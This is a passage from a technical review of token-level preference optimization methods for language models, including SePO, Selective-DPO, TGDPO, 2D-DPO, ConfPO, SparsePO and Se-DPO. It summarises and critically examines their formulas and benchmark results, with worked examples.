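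| Model | Before training | DPO | TPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, 7 billion | 61.5% | 58.3% | 51.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13 billion | 53.1% | 51.0% | 45.8% |
| Qwen2-VL, 7 billion | 29.0% | 28.1% | 18.8% |

The benchmark has only 96 questions, so the gap between DPO and TPO for Qwen2-VL is just nine answers. On AMBER, a larger hallucination test, the smaller LLaVA model's F1 score was 82.1 with DPO and 85.0 with TPO, while Qwen2-VL scored about the same with DPO (90.0) and TPO (89.9). Scores on general benchmarks stayed about the same or rose slightly for most models.

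Gu and colleagues also reversed the factors, so that training discouraged dependence on the image. The smaller LLaVA model's hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench then rose to 64.6%, above its level before training, so the direction of the added term matters. The amount of noise seems to matter less. TPO worked best with 500 of 1,000 possible noise steps, but even with zero steps it clearly beat DPO. Gu and colleagues attribute this to small losses when their code converted the image to another format and back. Much of the benefit survived even though such a slight change gives the model little basis for telling visual words from others.

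## Can a learned or annotated reward choose the tokens?

TIS-DPO's best variant needed two DPO-trained models to score the tokens. One is enough if the starting model replaces the one trained to prefer worse responses, because the score then equals the implicit token reward divided by β. Selective Preference Optimization (SePO) uses this score to pick the tokens to train on, and TGDPO turns it into weights. Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO) uses the same reward in reinforcement learning. All three get their token rewards from labels on whole responses, and many ways of dividing credit among the tokens fit those labels equally well. 2D-DPO adds information by having GPT-4 grade every sentence.

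### SePO: training on 30% of the tokens

For *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 assign rewards to the tokens of 1,000 examples. In chosen responses to ordinary instructions, the top 35.6% of tokens accounted for 80% of the reward. They concluded that most of the remaining tokens add noise, and designed their method, SePO, to leave them out.

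SePO starts with a small model that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning. DPO training on some or all of the preference pairs turns this base model into the oracle. Both models then read every response in the dataset, and each token gets the score

$$s_t = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{oracle}}(y_t \mid c_t)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_t \mid c_t)}$$

In each chosen response, SePO keeps the k% of tokens with the highest scores. In each rejected response, it keeps the k% with the lowest, which are the tokens that the oracle has learned to avoid. The policy, usually a larger model, then trains on the kept tokens alone:

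$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SePO}} = -\log \sigma\left( \frac{\beta}{n^+} \sum_{t \in K^+} \log \pi_\theta(y_t^+ \mid c_t^+) - \frac{\beta}{n^-} \sum_{t \in K^-} \log \pi_\theta(y_t^- \mid c_t^-) \right)$$

$K^+$ and $K^-$ are the sets of kept tokens, and $n^+$ and $n^-$ are their sizes. This is SimPO's loss on a subset of the tokens, without the constant γ. Each response has total weight 1 for any k, so dropping tokens raises the weight of the rest.

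Suppose the prompt asks when Apollo 11 landed on the Moon, and the response is "Great question! It landed on 20 July 1969." The response has ten tokens, so SePO keeps three of them when k = 30%. The probabilities below are invented.

| Token | Base model | Oracle | Score | Kept if the response is chosen | Kept if it is rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.69 | | yes |
| question | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 | | yes |
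| ! | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.10 | | |
| It | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.10 | | |
| landed | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.08 | | |
| on | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.05 | | |
| 20 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.69 | yes | |
| July | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.02 | | yes |
| 1969 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.18 | yes | |
| . | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.41 | yes | |

If this is the chosen response, "20", "1969" and the full stop each get a weight of 1/3, compared with 1/10 if SePO kept all ten tokens. If the policy gives these tokens the same probabilities as the base model, their average log-probability is −0.84, which β then multiplies. SePO keeps the full stop because this oracle has learned to reward short answers, whether or not brevity decided the preference in this pair.

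The fixed quota can also make SePO penalise correct words in a rejected response. Only "Great" has a negative score, but SePO must keep three tokens, so it also penalises "July", which is correct and has a slightly positive oracle score.

### How many tokens does SePO need?

The main experiments kept 30% of the tokens. The oracles had 1 billion parameters or slightly more and were trained on all 61,135 pairs of UltraFeedback, a dataset that GPT-4 graded. GPT-4o judged the answers. The table shows the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for the three largest policies.

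| Method | Pythia, 6.9 billion | Llama 2 Chat, 7 billion | Llama 2 Chat, 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 5.0% | 5.4% | 8.4% |
| DPO | 12.8% | 7.8% | 13.7% |
| SimPO | 11.8% | 13.6% | 16.4% |
| SePO | 14.3% | 14.4% | 17.5% |

SePO also had the highest length-controlled win rate on two smaller policies and the highest Arena-Hard score on all five. Its leads over the next-best method on AlpacaEval 2 were only 0.5 to 1.5 points, about the sampling error of a test with 805 instructions. On the mathematics and coding parts of MT-Bench, SePO won only 40% of comparisons. Yang and colleagues suspect that training on scattered tokens breaks up the chain of reasoning.

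They then varied the share of tokens kept in each response, testing all 25 combinations of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. On the 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the win rate rose from 8.4% with 10% of the tokens in both responses to 14.8% with 50%, and stayed near 14.7% at higher shares. Keeping only 30% of the tokens did little harm but gave no clear benefit. With nearly all the tokens included, SePO's loss still scored almost twice as high as DPO, so most of SePO's lead on this model comes from the loss rather than the choice of tokens.

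Keeping more tokens from the chosen response steadily helped TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter policy, but raising the share kept from the rejected response from 10% to 90% lowered its win rate at four of the five chosen-response shares. Yang and colleagues think the extra rejected tokens include good ones, which training then suppresses.

Keeping 30% of the tokens saves little computation. The policy still has to process the whole response, because every kept token depends on the text before it. SePO does save memory during the main training run by leaving out the reference model.

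### How good does the oracle have to be?

Yang and colleagues also offer a theorem to justify training the oracle on a random part of the data. It states that the resulting reward is, on average, no higher than the reward learned from all the data. The proof assumes that the policies trained on random subsets average out to the policy trained on everything. Random subsets do average out to the full dataset, but this doesn't guarantee that the policies trained on them will. Even if the theorem held, it would only bound the reward for whole responses, while SePO needs the oracle to rank tokens correctly within each response.

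The oracle needed most of the data. Trained on 70% of the pairs, it still brought the 7-billion-parameter Llama policy to 13.7%. But the policies ended up worse than before their own training when the oracle was trained on less than 40% of the pairs for TinyLlama, less than 50% for the 7-billion-parameter Llama and less than 70% for the 13-billion-parameter Llama.

Losing useful tokens does not easily explain failures this large. A random 30% of the tokens would, on average, push the policy in the same direction as all of them, so even an uninformative oracle should allow some improvement. Perhaps the weaker oracles tended to select harmful tokens, or the training runs failed for another reason. Yang and colleagues report no runs with randomly selected tokens, which would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

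The ranking may also depend on how long the oracle trains. Zhao and colleagues compared checkpoints from one training run and found that the 20% of tokens with the largest implicit rewards earlier in the run had only limited overlap with the top 20% at the end.

A small oracle can guide a much larger policy. With a 410-million-parameter oracle, the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia policy reached a win rate of 13.0%, slightly above DPO's 12.8%. A 1.4-billion-parameter oracle raised the rate by another 1.8 points. With a 70-million-parameter oracle, the win rate was about 5.7%, barely above the untrained policy's 5.0%. The smallest oracles gave most tokens similar scores, which made the extremes hard to pick out.

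Another test used Anthropic's HH-RLHF, an older preference dataset whose responses are weaker than those the 13-billion-parameter Llama model could already write. DPO lowered that model's Arena-Hard score from 12.0% to 10.6% and SimPO lowered it to 11.4%, while SePO raised it to 13.6%. This suggests that selecting tokens can limit the damage from poor data, though gentler training on all the tokens might have done the same. SePO is also restricted in practice, because the experiments required the oracle and the policy to split text into the same tokens.

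### Selecting tokens with a stronger reference model

Dong (2025), in *Not All Preferences are What You Need for Post-Training*, dropped the separate oracle. His method, Selective-DPO, ranks tokens by comparing the current policy with the reference model:

$$s_t = \begin{cases} \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid c_t) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid c_t) & \text{in the chosen response} \\ \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid c_t) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid c_t) & \text{in the rejected response} \end{cases}$$

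It keeps the top 40% of tokens and applies the DPO loss to them. These are the tokens with the lowest log-ratios in the chosen response and the highest in the rejected response, where the policy has made the least progress. They include any chosen tokens that have lost probability. This selection also gives the lowest possible margin for that number of tokens, so training continues on pairs that DPO would treat as learned.

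If the reference model is a copy of the starting policy, every score is zero at the start, so the ranking is arbitrary. Dong therefore recommends a better reference, either a model of the same size already trained with DPO or a larger one. The reference then serves the same purpose as SePO's oracle.

He tested this on two models whose names he withheld, using 80,000 preference pairs. Distill-DPO, shown in the table, transfers preferences from a larger model to a smaller one.

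| Method | Reference model | Arena-Hard, 0.5 billion | Arena-Hard, 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | – | 12.1% | 15.3% |
| DPO | The fine-tuned model | 13.4% | 16.6% |
| Selective-DPO | Instruction-tuned, same size | 14.5% | 17.9% |
| Distill-DPO | 10 or 33 billion | 20.3% | 24.7% |
| Selective-DPO | 10 or 33 billion | 22.5% | 26.9% |

Replacing a same-size reference model with a larger one raised Selective-DPO's score by 8 or 9 points. Dong attributes the gain to more accurate token selection, but the larger model also enters the loss, where it changes the margin and therefore how strongly each pair affects training. Distill-DPO gets most of the gain without selecting tokens. Selection can account for at most the remaining 2.2 points, which is little more than the sampling error on 500 prompts.

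The share of tokens kept mattered more in Selective-DPO than in SePO. With the smaller policy and the 10-billion-parameter reference, the Arena-Hard score was 18.7% when Selective-DPO kept 20% of the tokens, 22.5% with 40%, 20.9% with 60% and 19.3% with 80%. Dong attributes the decline to noise from unimportant tokens. But Selective-DPO doesn't rescale its weights, so going from 40% to 80% also doubles each response's total weight. Dong varied β only with the share fixed at 40%, and this changed the score by a similar amount, between 17.9% and 22.5%. A different β might therefore have removed much of the decline.

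Dong also saw scores fall on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions. He blames training that concentrates on subjective qualities such as style, and considers this a general weakness of DPO-based methods.

### TGDPO: an existing reward sets a factor for every token

In *TGDPO*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) keep all the tokens and multiply each log-ratio by a factor $f_t$ that depends on an existing token reward $\hat r_t$. Their derivation starts from the usual objective of reward minus a KL penalty. The best total over a whole response can't exceed the sum of the best values at each position, so they solve each position separately. They also draw the contexts from the training data instead of the policy's own text.

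At each position, they then divide the true reward r by the factor and look for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_t \sim \pi} \left[ \frac{r(c_t, y_t)}{\beta f_t} - \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid c_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid c_t)} \right]$$

The rest of the derivation matches the one for a varying penalty, with $\beta f_t$ in place of $\beta_t$. The result is the weighted margin with $w_t = f_t$, plus a remainder δ from the normalising terms.

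The early steps already weaken the connection to the original objective. A policy can raise an upper bound on a quantity without raising the quantity itself. Dividing by $f_t$ also changes the problem, because it halves the true reward of a token with a factor of 2.

Zhu and colleagues introduce a theorem for removing δ. Since δ doesn't depend on the policy and σ is an increasing function, the same policy maximises both σ(m + δ) and σ(m). This is correct for a single pair with a fixed label, but training fits many pairs with the same parameters, and annotators can disagree. If they prefer one response 73% of the time, the reward difference should be 1. When δ is 0.5, the correct weighted margin m is therefore 0.5, but training without δ pushes it towards 1.

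The theorem would also make SimPO's constant γ irrelevant, because γ doesn't depend on the policy either. Zhu and colleagues use this argument to present SimPO as a case of their framework, but when they tuned SimPO, they chose values of γ from 0.5 to 3.0.

For the token reward, they train a model with ordinary DPO and take its implicit token rewards. The factors are

$$f_t = \begin{cases} 1 + \alpha\, \hat r_t & \text{in the chosen response} \\ 1 - \alpha\, \hat r_t & \text{in the rejected response} \end{cases}$$

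where α is a positive constant. With α = 0.5, a token with a reward of 0.4 gets a factor of 1.2 in a chosen response and 0.8 in a rejected one. Zhu and colleagues claim that a factor below 1 gradually lowers the probability of a bad token in a chosen response. In fact, the loss still pushes the token up, just less strongly, as long as the factor is positive. A token in the shared prefix gets a net weight of $2\alpha \hat r_t$, so training reinforces whatever the first DPO model had learned about it.

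The TGDPO paper tested the method on three models. Each model generated five responses to every prompt, and a reward model (PairRM or ArmoRM) picked the best and the worst to form a pair. The table gives win rates in percent, with DPO first and TGDPO second.

| Model | Reward model | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench, against GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion | PairRM | 41.7 → 43.9 | 30.4 → 34.3 | 37.5 → 41.9 |
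| Llama 3, 8 billion | ArmoRM | 40.8 → 42.5 | 36.2 → 40.5 | 46.3 → 45.0 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | ArmoRM | 29.6 → 35.8 | 23.2 → 25.4 | 29.4 → 36.9 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | ArmoRM | 40.8 → 43.0 | 26.4 → 30.7 | 43.1 → 46.9 |

TGDPO beat DPO in 11 of the 12 comparisons, and SimPO and TDPO never scored above TGDPO. The largest gains on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench were with Llama 3.2, where DPO and TGDPO used the same β and learning rate, so those settings can't explain the difference. Zhu and colleagues don't report length-controlled win rates, so longer answers may explain some of the improvement on AlpacaEval 2.

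### Robust weights or weights that hardly matter?

For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model with PairRM labels, Zhu and colleagues took token rewards from two DPO models, one much better than the other.

| β of the DPO model that supplied the rewards | That model's own scores | TGDPO with its rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 34.8 on AlpacaEval 2, 26.7 on Arena-Hard | 42.8 and 34.3 |
| 0.01 | 41.7 on AlpacaEval 2, 30.4 on Arena-Hard | 43.9 and 34.3 |

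The TGDPO paper concludes that its method is robust to the quality of the token reward. The results could also mean that precise credit matters little, and that almost any reasonable set of factors would have worked. The test can't distinguish between these explanations, because benchmark scores measure a whole policy and not its ranking of tokens. Two DPO models with different values of β may write answers of different quality and still give high rewards to the same tokens. Random rewards, or real ones shuffled within each response, would have been a stricter test.

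The published settings suggest a simpler explanation for the similar results: the factors hardly differ from 1. In the better of the two runs, the rewards came from a model with β = 0.01, and α was 0.5. If that model raises a token's probability about sevenfold, the log-ratio is 2, so the reward is 0.02 and the factor is 1.01. A factor of 1.5 would require a log-ratio of 100.

With factors this close to 1, TGDPO should behave almost exactly like plain DPO with β = 0.1, the value TGDPO used in its loss. But DPO with that β scored 34.8% on AlpacaEval 2, about 9 points below TGDPO. Weights of 1.01 can't plausibly produce such a gap. Either the code scaled the token rewards differently from the published formula, or the runs differed in some other way.

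The convergence tests raise the same doubt. Zhu and colleagues trained for a full pass through the data with α = 0.5, but with α = 2 the loss had converged by step 50. Under the formula, this change in α would raise the factor for a log-ratio of 2 only from 1.01 to 1.04. Scores at convergence nevertheless stayed between 42.5% and 43.9% on AlpacaEval 2 for three values of α. When trained to convergence, DPO fell to 30.7% and SimPO to 4.6%.

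Another experiment suggests that the source of the token rewards can matter. Starting from a Llama model trained only with supervised fine-tuning, TGDPO scored 12.8% on AlpacaEval 2 with token rewards from DPO and 26.9% with token rewards from SimPO. Plain DPO scored 9.9% and plain SimPO 16.4%. However, the version with SimPO's rewards also used a β one tenth as large and an α six times as large, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward source.

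*Extreme Region Policy Distillation* (2026) raises the more general question of what a token reward can add when the reward model and the policy share the same starting point and training data. As with TIS-DPO, some of the benefit may come simply from an additional training run on the same pairs.

### 2D-DPO: a judge grades each sentence

An annotator who grades parts of a response does supply new information. *2D-DPO* (Li, He and colleagues, 2024) splits the responses in HelpSteer2, an existing preference dataset, into sentences, with special rules for code and tables. GPT-4 grades each sentence from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, safety, completeness and clarity, using a separate prompt for each aspect. The sentence's score $g_k$ is a weighted average of these five grades, with 40% of the weight on correctness and 30% on helpfulness.

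2D-DPO keeps the same number of sentences from both responses, namely as many as the one with fewer sentences contains. It takes the highest-scoring sentences from the chosen response and the lowest-scoring ones from the rejected response. It pairs the best chosen sentence with the worst rejected one, the second-best with the second-worst, and so on, and applies a separate DPO loss to each pair. According to the published code, every token in sentence k has the weight

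$$w_k = \frac{1 + g_k / 4}{\text{average of } 1 + g_j / 4 \text{ over the kept sentences } j}$$

The weights therefore average 1 over the kept sentences of each response, and no sentence can have more than twice the weight of another. This separates the distribution of the weights from their overall level better than unscaled weights would.

The formula gives more weight to higher-scoring sentences in the rejected response, so training pushes them down harder. Suppose the response keeps both of its sentences, which score 0 and 4. Their weights are 0.67 and 1.33, so training pushes the perfect sentence down twice as hard as the useless one. Li and colleagues describe the opposite behaviour, in which good parts of a rejected response are pushed down less. Dropping the highest-scoring sentences does spare some good parts, but no sentences are dropped when the rejected response has fewer sentences.

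They trained two instruction-tuned models and also tested 1D-DPO, a version that uses only the helpfulness grades. GPT-4 Turbo was the judge.

| Method | Qwen2 7B, Arena-Hard | Qwen2 7B, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama 3 8B, Arena-Hard | Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 25.1 | 30.7 | 25.4 | 27.1 |
| DPO | 29.4 | 29.1 | 25.9 | 31.7 |
| 1D-DPO | 29.8 | 31.1 | 26.7 | 31.8 |
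| 2D-DPO | 30.3 | 31.5 | 27.0 | 32.1 |

The AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-controlled win rates. 2D-DPO scored highest in every comparison, but on Arena-Hard it led DPO by only about one point, with 95% intervals of about ±2 points. The comparison may also favour 2D-DPO, because all the methods used β = 0.2, the value at which 2D-DPO did best on Qwen2, while SimPO normally needs a β about ten times as large.

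During training, 2D-DPO kept the policy closer to the reference model than DPO or 1D-DPO did, measured by KL divergence on both responses. This could mean fewer unintended changes to the model, but Li and colleagues didn't test general knowledge or skills, and they list this as a limitation.

### What sentence grades cost and what they miss

Grading sentences takes far more labelling than comparing two responses. One example response in Li and colleagues' paper has 14 sentences and needs 70 grades, and the other response in the pair must be graded too. To check the quality of the grades, they had five people review each of 500 GPT-4 annotations. The share accepted by a majority ranged from 84.7% for completeness to 99.4% for safety. These figures may overstate how often people would have agreed independently, because the reviewers judged existing grades instead of writing their own.

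A cheaper alternative to grading with GPT-4 is to train a model to imitate its grades. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2 72B to do this, and it matched GPT-4's grades 71.5% of the time for clarity and 74.5% for helpfulness. They then had the policy write new responses to 1,000 prompts, graded these with the trained model and repeated the process. After three rounds, Qwen2 7B scored 30.7% on Arena-Hard, about the same as with GPT-4's grades.

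| Method | Smallest unit with its own score | Labels beyond the preference pairs | Additional model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SePO | Token | None | A small oracle and its base model |
| Selective-DPO | Token | None | A stronger reference model |
| TGDPO | Token | None | A DPO-trained model |
| 2D-DPO | Sentence | Five grades per sentence | A judge for the grades |

Token scores are much easier to obtain and can, in principle, single out one wrong number. In the summary that wrongly mentions an offer of 250k, a sentence grade lowers the scores of both "offer" and "250k", although only the salary is wrong. But the judge grades correctness by reading the sentence, while token scores are based on patterns in labels for whole responses. A judge that marked the wrong words within a sentence could combine both advantages, but this would require even more detailed annotation.

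## Can the model in training supply the weights itself?

Token weights can be computed from values that training already produces, without an extra model or a judge. These values include each token's probability under the policy, its log-ratio and the reference model's hidden states, and they take little or no extra computation. ConfPO, SparsePO, Se-DPO and PORT all derive weights this way. These methods add no information about why annotators preferred a response, so any gain must come from using the same labels more efficiently. They also differ on whether to give more or less weight to tokens that are unlikely under the model.

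### ConfPO: training on the tokens the policy finds unlikely

Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *ConfPO*, keep only the tokens whose probability is no higher than the average for their response:

$$K = \Big\{ t : \pi_\theta(y_t \mid c_t) \le \frac{1}{|y|} \sum_{j=1}^{|y|} \pi_\theta(y_j \mid c_j) \Big\}$$

The loss is the same as SimPO's, except that it averages the log-probabilities of only the kept tokens. The selection changes as the policy changes, and it adds almost no computation because SimPO already calculates these probabilities.

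In the Apollo 11 example, the base model's ten probabilities average 0.565. ConfPO would keep "Great", "It", "landed", "20" and the full stop, whether the response is chosen or rejected. It would drop "1969", which has a probability of 0.80, although a wrong year would make the answer false.

ConfPO's rationale comes from psycholinguistics, where an unexpected word conveys more information than a predictable one. In one of the paper's examples, the number 22 is split into two tokens. The policy is unsure of the first digit but nearly certain of the second, so ConfPO keeps only the first. Yoon and colleagues found that a few tokens, mostly unlikely ones, have much larger gradients than the rest. But this is largely a consequence of how models turn scores into probabilities, as the 2(1 − p) rule shows, so it doesn't mean that these tokens decided the preference.

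Training on only some of the response's tokens gives more direct evidence. SimPO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 stayed flat or fell when training used only the tokens with above-average probability. The win rate was higher when training used only the tokens below the average than when it used all of them.

Yoon and colleagues also tested a random selection of the same share of tokens, a control that SePO lacked. On the Mistral and Llama 3 base models, random selection reached length-controlled win rates of 23.3% and 24.0%, compared with 28.9% and 28.3% for ConfPO. It did worse even than using every token, so the choice of tokens matters. This doesn't show that ConfPO finds the decisive tokens, because it may beat random selection simply by preserving more of SimPO's update. In the Apollo example, the five kept tokens supply 77% of the total gradient size under the 2(1 − p) rule, whereas a random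 half would supply 50% on average.

The comparison with SimPO itself is therefore more informative. The table gives win rates in percent, with SimPO first and ConfPO second.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral base, 7 billion | 27.1 → 28.9 | 23.4 → 26.7 | 13.8 → 16.9 |
| Mistral instruction-tuned, 7 billion | 37.0 → 39.1 | 37.3 → 38.4 | 21.0 → 22.4 |
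| Llama 3 base, 8 billion | 27.0 → 28.3 | 25.7 → 32.7 | 21.1 → 23.8 |
| Llama 3 instruction-tuned, 8 billion | 48.8 → 49.1 | 44.4 → 45.0 | 32.6 → 32.8 |

ConfPO scored higher in all 12 comparisons, but its length-controlled leads of 0.3 to 2.1 points are small compared with the standard deviation of each raw win rate, about 1.6 points. The 7-point gain in raw win rate on the Llama base model comes mostly from the answers becoming about 50% longer.

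ConfPO kept about 40% of the tokens at the start of training on the base models, and 45% to 49% by the end. Since the loss averages over the kept tokens, each one starts with about 2.5 times the weight it would have in SimPO with the same β. The best β for both Llama models was 1.0, which gives a kept token about the same weight as it would have in SimPO with β = 2.5. So on these models, ConfPO is close to SimPO with the confident tokens removed.

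Yoon and colleagues trained both base models with many settings and plotted performance against KL divergence, a measure of drift from the starting model. ConfPO performed better than SimPO for the same amount of drift. The researchers conclude that leaving out unimportant tokens avoids pointless changes to the model. However, they tested only chat performance, so the plots don't show whether ConfPO preserves other skills better than SimPO.

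They also applied the selection to DPO. The length-controlled win rate rose from 18.1% to 23.3% on the Mistral base model and from 25.4% to 29.4% on the Llama base model. These gains are larger than those with SimPO but harder to interpret. The DPO version doesn't rescale its weights, so keeping 40% of the tokens also removes 60% of each response's total weight. The DPO models in the comparison also came from an earlier study.

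ConfPO can again cause an unwanted change in the probability of a shared prefix. Suppose a token in the prefix has a probability of 0.60, and the average token probability is 0.65 in the chosen response and 0.55 in the rejected one. ConfPO keeps the token in the chosen response because it is below that average, and drops it in the rejected response because it is above that average, so training raises its probability.

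### SparsePO: masks from the reference model

Christopoulou, Cardenas and colleagues (2024), in *SparsePO*, start from TDPO's loss, which contains KL terms as well as log-ratios. They multiply each token log-ratio by a mask $u_t$ and the KL divergence at that position, $D_t$, by a mask $d_t$:

$$m = \beta \left( \sum_t u_t^+ \rho_t^+ - \sum_t u_t^- \rho_t^- \right) - \beta \left( \sum_t d_t^+ D_t^+ - \sum_t d_t^- D_t^- \right)$$

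The mask $u_t$ is a token weight. The second mask can be the same as the first or separate.

One version, MaPO, calculates a single mask from the reference model's activations, the numbers its layers produce while reading the text. For each layer output, it averages the activations at every token and standardises these averages over the response. It then averages the results across all layer outputs. Tokens with unusually high activations get large mask values.

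Standardised values average zero over a response, so some must be negative, but the derivation requires masks between 0 and 1. A further step must bring the values into that range. Standardising also makes each mask depend on later text, which violates the conditions for an exact derivation.

The other version learns the masks along with the policy. It combines the reference model's hidden states $h_t^{(l)}$ from every layer $l$:

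$$u_t = \text{ReLU}\left( \sum_l v_l\, \text{ReLU}\big( a^{(l)} \cdot h_t^{(l)} + b^{(l)} \big) \right)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so some tokens drop out completely. Training sets $v_l$, $a^{(l)}$ and $b^{(l)}$. Christopoulou and colleagues first tried separate masks for chosen and rejected responses, but these overfitted, so both responses now share one set of parameters. Sharing them also means that a token in a shared prefix still cancels, because it has the same hidden states in both responses and therefore the same mask.

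SparsePO's KL term has the opposite sign from TDPO's, because Christopoulou and colleagues replace $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$ in TDPO's derivation with $+\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$. They say that their loss becomes TDPO's when every mask equals 1, but the published formula does not. SparsePO's loss falls when the policy stays close to the reference model on the chosen response and drifts from it on the rejected one. This may well be better than TDPO's loss, which encourages drift on the chosen response.

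The share of tokens that the learned masks remove depends on the task. When GPT-2 Large learned to write positive film reviews, the log-ratio mask was zero for about 80% of tokens at first and as few as 20% by the end of training. For Python code, the mask removed fewer tokens from the log-ratio term, and the share hardly changed during training. Christopoulou and colleagues explain that almost any token in a program can break it. They got the best results with 20% to 40% of tokens masked for code and summaries, and 60% to 80% for dialogue.

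In one film review, the separate log-ratio mask left weight only on phrases that express an opinion, such as "watch it again". A mask shared with the KL term covered more words and was noisier. This comparison, like the coloured examples from DPO and TIS-DPO, is a judgement by eye on a few sentences.

In the film-review experiment, a sentiment classifier scored MaPO's outputs higher than DPO's at moderate levels of drift. The learned masks allowed much larger drift with little or no loss in sentiment score. This fits the aim of freeing some tokens from the KL penalty, but it doesn't show that there were fewer unwanted changes.

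The dialogue experiment bears more directly on collateral change. Christopoulou and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model to be helpful and harmless, then tested its reasoning, knowledge and instruction following. Its average score was 7.2 out of 100 before preference training and 5.7 after DPO, while the three masked versions scored between 6.3 and 6.7. Masking seems to have preserved more of the model's abilities, but the model was so weak that most of the average came from one instruction-following test. The comparison also doesn't include how helpful or harmless the models became, so the masked versions may have preserved more because they learned less.

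The results on code were mixed. Given 100 attempts per problem, a 1-billion-parameter StarCoder model trained with a shared mask solved 64.8% of the problems in MBPP, compared with 62.4% when trained with DPO. On HumanEval, another set of programming problems, DPO did better, with 46.3% against 42.7%.

### Se-DPO: reward size divided by noise

Se-DPO recalculates its weights at every step from the policy's own implicit rewards. Zhao and colleagues justify them with a small optimisation problem. They treat each implicit token reward as a noisy reading of a true one:

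$$\hat r_t = r_t^* + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon_t) = \sigma_t^2$$

If the noise is independent from token to token, the weighted sum $\sum_t w_t \hat r_t$ has variance $\sum_t w_t^2 \sigma_t^2$. They look for the weights that minimise this variance while the signal, $\sum_t w_t |r_t^*|$, keeps a fixed value C. Without that condition, the answer would be to set every weight to zero. The standard method is to add the condition with a multiplier λ and set the derivative for each weight to zero:

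$$\frac{\partial}{\partial w_t} \left[ \sum_j w_j^2 \sigma_j^2 - \lambda \Big( \sum_j w_j |r_j^*| - C \Big) \right] = 2 w_t \sigma_t^2 - \lambda |r_t^*| = 0 \quad \Longrightarrow \quad w_t \propto \frac{|r_t^*|}{\sigma_t^2}$$

Suppose one token has a reward of 0.2 with variance 0.04, and another has a reward of 0.1 with variance 0.01. The ratios of reward to variance are 5 and 10, so the token with the smaller reward gets twice the weight. If the weights average 1, the two weights are 0.67 and 1.33. The weighted sum of the rewards is then 1.41 times its standard deviation, compared with 1.34 for equal weights.

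The independence assumption seems reasonable, since Zhao and colleagues measured a correlation below 0.05 between the noise at neighbouring tokens. The absolute value is harder to defend. A chosen token with a reward of −0.4 counts as much towards the signal as one with +0.4, although it lowers the margin. If the condition used each token's signed contribution to the margin, tokens that lower the margin would get a weight of zero.

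Unequal weights also change what the sum estimates. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the preference depends on the unweighted total of the rewards, so a less noisy estimate of a different total isn't necessarily an improvement.

### From the formula to a small network

The true reward and its variance are unknown, so Se-DPO uses substitutes. The size of the current implicit reward, $|\hat r_t|$, stands in for $|r_t^*|$. For the variance, it uses the entropy of the reference model's prediction:

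$$H_t = -\sum_v \pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid c_t) \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid c_t)$$

where the sum runs over every possible next token. Entropy is near zero when the reference model is almost certain of the next token, and high when many tokens are plausible. Small changes in the policy can then alter the log-ratio considerably, so Zhao and colleagues expect the implicit reward to be less reliable.

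They tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, measuring how much each token's implicit reward varied over the second half of training. This variation had a rank correlation of 0.86 with entropy. But variation between checkpoints isn't the same as error, because a reward that grows steadily as the model learns something useful also varies. The correlation was also weaker for tokens with large rewards, where the weights matter most.

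Dividing a token's reward by its entropy can give routine tokens too much weight when the reference model is nearly certain. A routine token with a reward of 0.01 and an entropy of 0.01 has a ratio of 1, while a token with a reward of 0.5 and an entropy of 2 has a ratio of 0.25. Se-DPO therefore passes the reward and entropy to a network with 16 hidden units and 65 parameters, which outputs a positive weight. It uses the same network at every position in both responses. The network trains on the same loss as the policy, with a learning rate of 0.001, compared with 0.0000005 for the 8-billion-parameter policy.

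Se-DPO then divides each weight by the average weight in its response. The weights in each response add up to its length, as in DPO, so Se-DPO changes only how that total is distributed across the tokens.

Because all the implicit rewards start at zero, Se-DPO uses equal weights during a warm-up of about the first 4% of steps, then switches on the network. On a 3-billion-parameter model, the whole procedure took 104 minutes, compared with 97 for DPO.

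### Do the important tokens change during training?

Zhao and colleagues argue that weights must follow the policy because the important tokens change. In a separate training run, only 33.6% of the tokens in the top 20% by learned weight at an early checkpoint were still in the top 20% at the end. Two random selections would overlap by 20%. The overlap for implicit rewards was 56%.

The tokens that made one response better than the other don't change while the model trains, so an overlap this low suggests that the early weights, the late weights or both mostly measure something else. They may reflect what the policy has yet to learn, which changes during training, or they may be noise. Zhao and colleagues think that noise early in training also explains why other researchers found large implicit rewards on punctuation.

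The weights also reinforce themselves. A token whose probability happens to move early has a larger implicit reward, which can give it a larger weight and make it move further. Treating the final weights as a better measure of importance assumes that this process settles on the right tokens. Examples give this assumption some support, since variable names tended to have larger weights than comment markers in code and characters' names stood out in stories, but line breaks also had large weights in poems.

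### Better chat scores and a lower MT-Bench score

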